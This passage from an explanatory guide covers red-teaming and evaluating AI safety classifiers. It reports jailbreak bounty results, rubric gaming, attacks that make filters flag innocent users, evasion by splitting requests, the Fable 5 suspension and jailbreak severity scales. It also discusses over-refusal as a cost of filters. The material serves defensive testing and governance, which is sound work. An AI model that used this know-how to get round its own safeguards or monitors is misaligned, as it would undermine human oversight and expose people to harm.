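In one published example, the rubric has 12 points and an answer from the unprotected model scores 10. If 10 is also that model's average, a tester needs 5 to pass. One submission scored 8, but Anthropic's researchers read it and judged it less useful for causing harm than the unprotected model's answer. It mentioned many of the right things without the context needed to act on them.

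*Constitutional Classifiers* concludes that the most successful participants mainly exploited the rubric and did not really defeat the filter. That may well be right, but it also suits Anthropic, so outside specialists should read the highest-scoring responses too. They should also read some that narrowly failed, because a dangerous answer that takes an unusual route can score poorly on a rubric.

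Automatic graders can also refuse to grade a submission or grade it inconsistently. In the public demonstration, the grader, a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun. It regraded the two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, because a single error in their grading could have changed the headline result.

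The owner has to confirm that each submitted response is real. Anthropic required participants to provide their message identifiers. If a report had passing answers to at least two questions, Anthropic used the identifiers to retrieve the original text and regrade it.

### Handling dangerous findings

A successful red team produces a working method for getting past the filter, and perhaps some harmful answers. The grading rubrics are sensitive too, because a list of what a correct answer must contain gives away part of the answer. Only the people who grade the answers and repair the filter should have access to this material, and the filter's owner should decide before the test how long to keep it.

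Participants need to know what they may do with any weakness they find. Anthropic asked people in its demonstration to follow a responsible disclosure policy, which meant reporting weaknesses to the developer, and it later added explicit terms on storing and using their data. To screen applicants for its first programme, Anthropic used a language model to score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and mostly invited those with high scores.

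Software companies have long handled reports of security flaws, but a weakness in a filter may be harder to fix than an ordinary bug. *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), by the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. At a minimum, the filter's owner should name somebody who can restrict the service on the day a serious report arrives. The owner should also have a private way to warn other companies if the same bypass might work on their models.

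The invented owner writes these decisions down before anyone starts:

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Six contractors and four bounty hunters, none of whom worked on the filter |
| Target | A copy of the public service, with the filter frozen at its threshold of 0.5 |
| Information | A written description of the filter, but not its scores |
| Feedback | Pass or fail on each answer, at most once every five minutes |
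| Questions | Eight, chosen by biologists, forbidden by the policy but with answers that aren't hazardous |
| Time | 80 hours each, taken from logs |
| Pay | A wage for the contractors, and for everyone a bonus that rises steeply with the number of questions answered |
| Universal jailbreak | One strategy that gets at least half the unprotected model's score on all eight questions |
| Findings | Private reports, which a named manager reads the same day |

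### Anthropic's 2025 programme and demonstration

For its first large programme, published in February 2025, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. It estimates that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's more familiar figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the bottom of that range.

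Participants received ten questions and a description of the system, and the top reward was $15,000. For most of the programme, they could resubmit each report once after learning which answers had passed. They submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic counted 85 after removing those that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a resubmission.

No report answered all ten questions, even when answers needed only half as much detail as the unprotected model's. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required equal detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six only by combining several reports.

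Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. *Constitutional Classifiers* defines one as a strategy that works on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain and gives highly detailed answers, but participants had to get answers to all ten questions to succeed. If getting answers to seven of the ten with half the detail had been enough, nine reports would have qualified.

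The prototype's refusal rate of about 44% nevertheless made it unfit for use. On a service the size of the invented one, it would refuse about 440,000 exchanges a day to stop 100 forbidden ones. The high refusal rate also limits what we can infer about later versions from the red team's failure. A version that ordinary people could use would have to block far less, which would give an attacker many more ways to get past it. Any report of a red-team result should therefore give the refusal rate at the same settings.

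The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and used eight questions about chemical weapons and a newer version of the classifiers. Anthropic counts 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours. Its chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out people who tried but didn't pass it.

Four people answered all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and a second to be borderline, because the second method needed substantial changes for some questions and the model hadn't supplied all of the last answer by itself. The other two did not meet the contest's definition. On the third day, Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to answer every question and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four a total of $55,000.

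Participants in the demonstration had advantages that a criminal would lack. They got rapid feedback from the grader, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, Anthropic could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. But 3,700 hours is little compared with the time the public could spend attacking a popular product over a year.

The subject, the number of questions, the participants and the feedback all changed between the two exercises, along with the classifiers, so comparing the results can't show which of these made the difference. The newer classifiers may have been weaker, since they refused far less.

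### The 2026 programme

Cunningham and colleagues used much the same method to test four systems, the ones compared earlier for cost and refusals. Participants had eight target questions. The researchers defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them, with each answer scoring at least half as high on the rubric as an unprotected model's answer.

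| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight at half detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | Not stated |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The rate for the last system is just over a quarter of the rate for the first, although with counts this small some of the differences could be due to chance. The four complete attacks on the first system took an average of 27 hours to develop, according to the people who found them. The one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and the only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30.

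Dividing by queries is a sensible way to allow for different amounts of testing, but queries don't all take the same effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, averaging about 114 queries an hour. Many of those queries were probably small variations or came from automated tools. If one campaign attracted people who think for an hour between attempts and another attracted people who send hundreds an hour, the second would have a lower rate per query even if both groups found the same weaknesses in the same time.

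The researchers also counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. That is reasonable, but the 5% cutoff affects every rate in the table.

The rules changed for the third and fourth systems. Participants got free access without credits, practice questions with their rubrics, and rewards that favoured universal attacks, and four of the eight questions were new. Better preparation should have made participants more likely to break these filters, while the new questions could have made that easier or harder. The first two systems are therefore easier to compare with each other than with the last two, though they protected different Claude models.

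Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack from the bounty programme answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. For the other three systems, they use the easier standard of half the detail. Because the entry for the third system is missing, a reader can't tell whether any of its five high-risk vulnerabilities would have met that easier standard.

Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty hunters had made hundreds of thousands of queries without finding one that worked at full detail. So a bounty programme with no complete success is evidence about the people who took part, and others may do better. The paper doesn't report whether the same experts attacked the final system. Until somebody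 of that standard has tried and failed, its single vulnerability in 198,000 queries is only a good result against bounty hunters.

### Attacks on precision

All of these programmes paid people to extract forbidden answers. A red team can also try to make the filter block people who have done nothing wrong. An attacker might do this to disrupt a rival's product, get a particular user banned, or cause so many complaints that the owner weakens the filter.

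An outsider could in principle trigger the filter in someone else's session, because filters often check text that the user didn't write. Something like this seems to have happened by accident to the researcher whose sessions Fable 5 kept moving to a weaker model, if he was right that the name of a connected tool was the cause. A red team would test whether an outsider could cause this on purpose.

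To test this, the owner sets up accounts that carry out ordinary, permitted tasks. The red-teamers may influence only what a stranger could influence on the real service, and they earn a reward when the filter flags these accounts. The owner compares the flag rate with that of similar accounts left alone. With the invented filter, about 5 in 100 sessions of 50 exchanges would have a false flag without an attack if errors were independent. If 40 in 100 sessions had a false flag during the attack, the red team would have succeeded.

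The owner should record how many users one attacker can affect, what happens to those users, how long the effect lasts and what the attack costs. A temporary switch to a weaker model is a nuisance, but an automatic ban would let a stranger close somebody's account, so a test that triggers a ban should continue until a person has reviewed and reversed it.

The invented filter could meet the requirements written so far and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack. It may wrongly flag up to 0.15% of permitted exchanges, or about 1,500 a day, and it currently wrongly flags about 1,000. An attacker could add nearly 500 false positives a day, enough to block every request from nine customers who each send 50 a day, and the filter would still pass. The owner therefore adds a requirement that, in the same 80 hours, no red-teamer may cause the filter to flag more than 1% of any test account's permitted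 exchanges.

The review queue needs its own test. Reviewers who can handle 2,000 flags a day can keep up with the usual 1,090, but they would fall behind if the number rose to 5,000. The owner could then miss the promised 24-hour deadline for having a person look at repeat offenders, even if the filter had flagged every one of them. A drill with harmless planted flags would show how quickly the queue backs up and whether the most serious cases still reach a reviewer first.

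## Judging what a red-team result shows

Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare, and 1 in the newest. Some of that difference may be due to heavier testing or luck, because the oldest system received three and a half times as many queries and both counts are small.

### Could the difference be luck?

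If attackers found vulnerabilities in the newest system at the same rate per query as in the oldest, they would find 3.7 on average in the 198,000 queries they sent. Finding only 1 would be a poor result for them, but not extraordinary.

To calculate how unusual it would be, assume that the two systems are equally robust and that every query has the same small chance of success. The two campaigns produced 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the newest system received a share s of the queries, where s = 198 ÷ 893, or about 22%. Each vulnerability therefore had a 22% chance of turning up in the newest system. The chance that no more than one of the 14 did so is:

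(1 − s)¹⁴ + 14 × s × (1 − s)¹³ = 0.030 + 0.119 ≈ 0.15

The table gives the same calculation for each of the newer systems against the oldest.

| System | Queries | Expected at the oldest system's rate | Found | Chance of finding so few if equally robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 4.2 | 2 | 25% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 10.6 | 5 | 11% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 3.7 | 1 | 15% |

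Researchers usually want this chance to be below 5% before they rule out luck, and none of the three comparisons gets there. The newest system's campaign was too short to settle the matter. If participants had found nothing at all in it, the chance would still have been about 4%. (The 15% is not the probability that the systems are equally robust. It is the probability of a count this low if they are.)

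Even these figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because queries aren't independent. Someone who finds a promising trick sends dozens of variations on it and may turn it into several successful attacks. If five people found all 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system, the result depends mostly on whether those five happened to join. The attackers, target questions, payments and protected models also changed between campaigns, so a much smaller probability would show that the campaigns differed, but not that the classifiers caused the difference.

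The three newer systems are probably harder to break than the oldest, although the counts can't rank the three against one another. Together, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest system, the chance of so few would be about 4.5%. This evidence is somewhat weaker if the comparison was chosen after seeing the results. But there was already reason to expect an improvement, because the researchers had designed the exchange classifier to stop attacks they knew worked on the oldest system.

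The counts also limit how much worse the newest system could be than the oldest. The newest system's 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, and the oldest system's measured rate was 0.019. On this evidence, the newest system is at worst about one and a half times as vulnerable, and it uses less than a twenty-eighth of the computing power. That may be the more useful finding for an owner deciding whether the newest system is an acceptable replacement.

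A system's minimum discovery time depends partly on how many vulnerabilities were found in it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the newest of the four systems had the highest minimum, at 30 hours. But red-teamers found only one vulnerability in it, so its minimum is also its average. If 14 discovery times came from the same distribution, one picked at random would exceed the lowest of the other 13 about 93% of the time.

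### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

"No universal jailbreak found" means only that a particular group of testers, working for a set time under set rules, did not find an attack that met the test's definition of a universal jailbreak. Another team might find one the next day, even if the filter hasn't changed.

Changing only the definition of a universal jailbreak can change a red-team result, as it could in Anthropic's 2025 programme. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports "zero universal jailbreaks" for the newest system, and indeed no attack on that system got answers to all eight target questions. But a footnote in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of target questions. The system's one high-risk vulnerability worked on more than five of the eight,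 so the count is arguably one by that definition.

Who does the searching matters at least as much. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks that bounty hunters had missed in the two-stage system. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An hour of that team's time isn't equivalent to an hour of an average participant's, so total hours across different groups mean very little.

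Comparing how long the same team takes to jailbreak different systems is more informative. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system it tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker puts the time for recent models at 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company. The speaker adds that because requests differ so much in difficulty, a model can look robust in its developer's tests and still produce offensive text for the public soon after launch.

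Suppose the owner in our example has ten red-teamers, and all of them fail after 80 hours each. The owner can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of similar people would succeed in the same time (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). If a hundred such people attacked the live service, two dozen successes would still be compatible with the test result, and any one of those who succeeded could help everyone else by publishing the method.

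The owner should report the search along with its result, for example:

> Six contractors and four bounty hunters, none of whom had worked on the filter, each attacked a frozen copy of the service for 80 logged hours. They had a written description of the filter and learned whether each answer passed. None of them used automated attack tools. At the threshold tested, the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The best attack answered five, after 61 hours.

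A developer who reports only "no universal jailbreak in 800 hours" leaves out the best attack and the obvious next test. The best attack shows how close the filter came to failing.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attackers failed to jailbreak Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but this shows only that they failed within the effort they made. Because the conditions were the same, these results are better evidence about relative strength than counts from separate bounty programmes.

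### What a mathematical proof can add

A red team can't try every attack, so a proof that no attack exists would be much stronger evidence. In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues published what they describe as the first formal safety analysis of this kind of classifier. They trained three small classifiers to detect toxic text and tried to prove that each would flag everything in a defined harmful region.

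They didn't attempt a proof about the whole classifier, which would be too complex. A classifier of this type first turns a text into a long list of numbers. A simple last step, called the classification head, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score. Kezins and colleagues examined only that last step. They ran 10,000 harmful texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. If number i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ in the box and has weight wᵢ, the lowest total anywhere in the box is:

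lowest total = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where b is a constant. The score always rises with the total, so if this one point scores above the threshold, everything in the box does. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time.

The proof can fail even when the filter catches every known case. Suppose each list has two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, b is zero, and the filter flags any positive total. Three harmful texts produce (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 4), with totals of 2, 3 and 2, so the filter flags all three. The box around these points also contains the corner (1, 4), whose total is −2. The proof fails because the filter would not flag that corner, even though there may be no text that produces it.

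All the boxes that Kezins and colleagues tested had gaps of this kind. They also modelled the harmful texts as overlapping bell-shaped clusters and calculated what share of the clusters scored above the threshold. At the usual threshold, that share was 90% for the classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for the one built on Llama and 55% for the one built on BERT. An owner might use these figures as a warning that many harmful texts lie close to the threshold, and could recalculate them with little effort after each update.

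A successful proof would also leave out many harmful texts. With the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts that the researchers had held back, so a proof about that box would not have covered the other 77%. Attackers who disguise their requests try to give them numerical representations unlike those of known harmful texts, which puts the requests outside the region the proof covers. The method could certify that a filter recognises harmful texts similar to known ones, but people would still need to look for new kinds of attack.

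Another proof supports the opposite conclusion. The security newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from Resilient Cyber, describes a June 2026 paper in which Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If he is right, we should expect every filter to have jailbreaks. Filters would then differ in how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak and how much harm it allows.

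### Turning effort into an estimate of harm

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how to base a decision on how much effort evasion takes. Its main claim is that the protected assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold, T, which the developer sets in advance. The case covers novices pursuing one route to large-scale harm.

Let p(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after working for time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long novices keep going. With a attempts a year and average damage D from each success, the expected harm per year is:

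R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The developer then compares the difference, called uplift, with T.

The red team's measurements enter through p. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would make Q requests per unit of time, and that getting the first r requests past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r). Then:

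p_protected(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r ÷ Q)

In this model, the novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but later. The safeguards reduce harm only because some people give up before they reach that chance.

In this invented example, people make 100 attempts a year, and a novice has to spend two hours on evasion for every hour of useful work, so the whole task takes three times as long.

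| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The protected assistant adds 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years, compared with 0.81 a year for the unprotected one. If the developer's limit is 0.1 a year, the protected assistant can launch.

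Now suppose the red team was less skilled than the developer believed, and evasion takes only one hour for every hour of useful work. If that raises the chance of success to 0.3% after three months and 2.5% after twelve, the protected assistant adds 0.23 successes a year, more than twice the limit. Halving the effort more than quadruples the uplift, so a modest error in the red team's estimate can reverse the decision.

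The red team supplies only E. Expert surveys supply the number of attempts, the damage, novices' persistence and their chance of success without the assistant. Experts estimate the remaining inputs from tests of the AI's dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they prefer it to having no model. They suggest choosing cautious values but warn that too much caution at every step would produce false alarms.

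They also list six assumptions behind the calculation and concede that some are false. One is that attempts are independent, though a single published jailbreak could help every novice at once. They therefore simulated a universal jailbreak appearing during deployment. With their example parameters, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to carry out their plans, so a developer that responded within a month would be in time. But the simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, and a widely reported one might attract more people.

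Another assumption is that novices send the protected assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one. A novice whose requests keep getting blocked could break a question into harmless-looking parts or take it to a weaker model. A red team may therefore take much longer to force answers to a fixed list of questions than a novice would need to find another way.

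The claim that the safeguards will stay in place may be the least examined. The evidence offered is a commitment to procedures and a judgment that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. One of Anthropic's own settings stopped its biology filters from acting on 133 million contractor exchanges, so an owner who uses this argument should add evidence about internal changes.

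A response time of a month may be quick enough if an attack takes a novice many months, but Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do when somebody could cause serious damage within days or with only a few requests, as might be possible with some cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute presents the safety case as one possible route, alongside showing that a model lacks the dangerous capability or strengthening society's defences against it.

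### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a commercial model went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about how to interpret one red-team finding. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary and other officials that the model had produced information useful for cyberattacks.

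On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The dispute was about how much the bypass would help an attacker, not whether the researchers had got past a safeguard. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, the company said the technique was narrow and had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models could find them too, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard.

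Anthropic's later account is more detailed and in one respect less favourable to the company, because it mentions the demonstration exploit, which the earlier statement left out. It also reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

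This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little danger. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because those outputs are only a sample of what the technique might have produced. The decisive test would be to use the same technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do and see whether Fable 5 completes them. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

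The government's side was harder to check because it published no technical evidence. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." Accounts of the warning also conflict. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic. It also relays a Fortune report in which a source familiar with Anthropic's position describes 90 minutes' notice, and a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used the same method. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputed it.

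Almost everyone involved had something at stake. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and it ran the comparison that made the bypass look minor. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but it also sells competing models, and AI Central's *Investor and Informant* notes that the order didn't affect them. Because these interests conflict, they don't show why Amazon contacted officials. AI Central adds that at least five other companies did so too. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that administration officials had clashed with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

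Outside critics were harsher than Anthropic. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes Fable 5 as the supposedly safe version of a more dangerous model and notes that users bypassed the restriction within days. This is accurate about robustness, but it doesn't address whether the bypass let anyone do harm they couldn't do before.

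Government testers' results were mixed. In June, Anthropic emphasised in a statement that testers, including the UK institute, had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing Anthropic's own model card, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak unlocked too narrow a range of abilities to count as universal. A reader who saw only Anthropic's statement would probably have assumed that the institute had failed to jailbreak the model.

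Anthropic retrained its classifier before the relaunch. The new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that in its post. FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5 held up in its tests came out in July, after the relaunch, so it doesn't establish how strong the original safeguards were.

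A temporary suspension can be reasonable while nobody knows what a bypass allows, especially if an attacker could use it within days. But the most important check in this case was to give the same tasks to other public models, which required no secret information and little time. CNAS recommends that government agencies have a standing process to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies and judge its severity before choosing a response.

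### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Anthropic intends each step up to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
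|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Output at expert level, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

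If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns the jailbreak level 0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Assessors may raise this level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it.

Assessors need that discretion because adding the scores treats the four axes as interchangeable. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret, narrow and laborious technique that lets experts cause severe damage could score 4 out of 16, while a public, easy and broad technique that barely improves on existing tools could score 13. Few people would consider the second more urgent. The rule against lowering the total stops a developer from arguing for a lower one when the result is inconvenient, although the developer can still dispute the individual axis scores.

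Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that lets a model find the flaw today gets level 0, because every scanner already detects it and the attacker gains nothing. A jailbreak with the same result would have received a higher level in December 2021, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then.

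A severity score therefore needs a date and a list of the existing tools used for comparison. The comparison also makes one company's score depend on its competitors' models. If attackers can break a rival model for under $300, an assessor has to decide whether that model's hidden abilities count as an existing tool. If they do, the least protected powerful model on the market lowers the severity scores of jailbreaks in every other model.

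The scale also measures capability gain, which most red-team grading leaves out. Capability gain compares a jailbroken answer with what other tools can do, whereas Anthropic's graders compare it with what the same model would say without safeguards. An attack could therefore pass on every target question and still get level 0 for capability gain. To score capability gain, a red team has to run the same tasks on other models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in that case would presumably have scored zero.

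That convenient result is a reason for someone else to do the scoring. Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid start but doubts people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. Its author discloses that he is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project, so he has a stake too. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. One of CNAS's four proposed axes, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, throughout a conversation or during long tasks the model carries out by itself.

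Resilient Cyber also warns against repeating a mistake made with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Many organisations used the score alone to decide what to repair first, although it doesn't reflect whether anybody is exploiting the flaw or what the affected system does. Similarly, the same jailbreak might be trivial in a customer-service chatbot and very serious in a model that can change a company's production systems.

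Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, proposed a CVSS-style system in November 2026 that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Whichever scale an owner adopts, they should keep the red team's findings alongside the score, because anyone who runs the model in a different setting will need those findings to score the jailbreak again.

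## Deciding whether to keep, repair or retire a filter

The owner in our example now has error rates, a cost rule and a plan for a red team, but each result shows only how the filter performed on the day of the test. Attackers learn, users change and engineers update the protected model. The owner therefore has to keep measuring after launch and decide in advance what to do about a bad result.

### Checks after launch

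False positives are easier to track than misses. Each month, reviewers read another 400 flags, as they did before launch. To track misses, staff plant 200 forbidden requests a month and check that the filter flags at least 170 of them, or 85%. A filter with a true recall of 90% would fail this check by chance about one month in a hundred, and one whose recall had fallen to 80% would pass about one month in twenty. Staff should keep replacing the planted requests, as they do with the test set.

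The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model ran for roughly two weeks on one access path without the classifiers that block biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the exposure came before anyone noticed. Staff could find a gap like this within a day by sending a daily test request that the classifiers should obviously block through every access path they know about, but they would miss gaps on any other path.

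An alarm on the flag rate takes almost no effort to run, but it mostly detects changes in false positives. If the invented filter suddenly missed half of the forbidden exchanges it used to catch, its daily flags would fall from 1,090 to 1,045. Nobody would notice, because the count varies by about 33 from day to day by chance. Over a month the drop would exceed chance variation, but a 4% change could just as easily come from the school holidays. A new kind of attack may not change the flag rate at all, because the filter lets the harmful exchanges through without flagging them.

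*Regime-Conditional Verification* describes a more sensitive alarm. Small probes use the filter's internal activations to estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong, and the alarm goes off when likely errors become more common. In a test on Llama Guard 3, the researchers gradually added ten categories of attack that were absent from the probes' training data to the traffic it checked. The alarm detected all ten, but typically only once the new material made up about 11.5% of traffic. On the invented service, that would be 115,000 exchanges a day, over a thousand times the current number of forbidden ones, so an alarm like this could detect a large increase in new abuse but not one careful attacker.

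Individual subjects and groups also need their own alarms. In an experiment on online comments, *DriftGuard* (2026) found that an alarm on overall change did not go off when an alarm on identity-related harm did. The model had also become more likely to miss toxic comments. On the invented service, false positives among chemists could rise from 10 to 60 a day while increasing total flags by less than 5%.

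Some changes call for an immediate full retest. A new version of the protected model may refuse fewer requests on its own, so the filter may matter much more. A new group of customers may ask different questions, and a new policy makes some of the old labels wrong. In its 2025 report on deployment safeguards, Anthropic committed to reconsidering its safeguards before releasing a significantly different model, putting a model into a new product or offering a new form of access such as fine-tuning. It also planned to look for jailbreaks on black markets, because people who can sell a jailbreak for more than the company's bounty have little reason to report it.

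In its report, Anthropic also promises a reassessment at least once a year. This is a useful backstop, but a filter can change much faster. The day after Fable 5 launched, a writer for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and the filter moved him to a weaker model. By the time he published his article, the same question got a normal answer.

### The six choices

When a check gives a bad result, the owner can do more than switch the filter off.

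| Choice | Suits a filter that | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Meets its requirement and beats the alternatives | Nobody looks again |
| Move the threshold | Ranks exchanges well but flags too many or too few | One kind of error falls and the other rises |
| Narrow the scope | Makes most of its mistakes on one subject or group | Attackers disguise requests as the exempted kind |
| Soften the action | Is often wrong but still useful as a warning | More harmful answers reach users |
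| Replace | Catches less than another filter at the same flag rate | The new filter has unknown weaknesses |
| Remove | Costs more than it prevents at every setting | Nobody sees what now gets through |

Narrowing the scope usually means retraining, which can change both kinds of error. In an experiment described in Anthropic's 2025 report, engineers trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks and tested it on later ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The retraining of Fable 5's cyber classifier in June 2026 had a similar side effect on harmless coding. The new classifier in Anthropic's experiment took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to test, although putting one into service can take days.

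An owner can also narrow the filter for certain people. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several models with looser biology safeguards. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers signals of how far it can trust an account. Narrowing the filter this way spares the users it most often flags by mistake, but it also makes their accounts worth stealing, so the owner has to monitor them for leaked credentials.

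Softening a filter's action can mean making it shorter as well as milder. OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety* explains that some accounts lost access to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex after safety checks and could regain it by joining a trusted-access programme. OpenAI planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases. If an account sends 50 requests a day and its owner needs ten days to regain access, mistakenly blocking the account affects 500 requests instead of one. But blocking single requests also penalises attackers less, because they can rephrase a blocked request and try again.

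### A procedure for retirement

As with the requirement, the owner should write down before launch what would count as failure and when somebody will check for it. Anthropic came close to writing such a criterion in 2025, when it predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It said it would consider costly remedies if they were available "far more frequently". Events could prove that prediction wrong, but without a number for "far more", the company would still have to decide afterwards whether it had failed.

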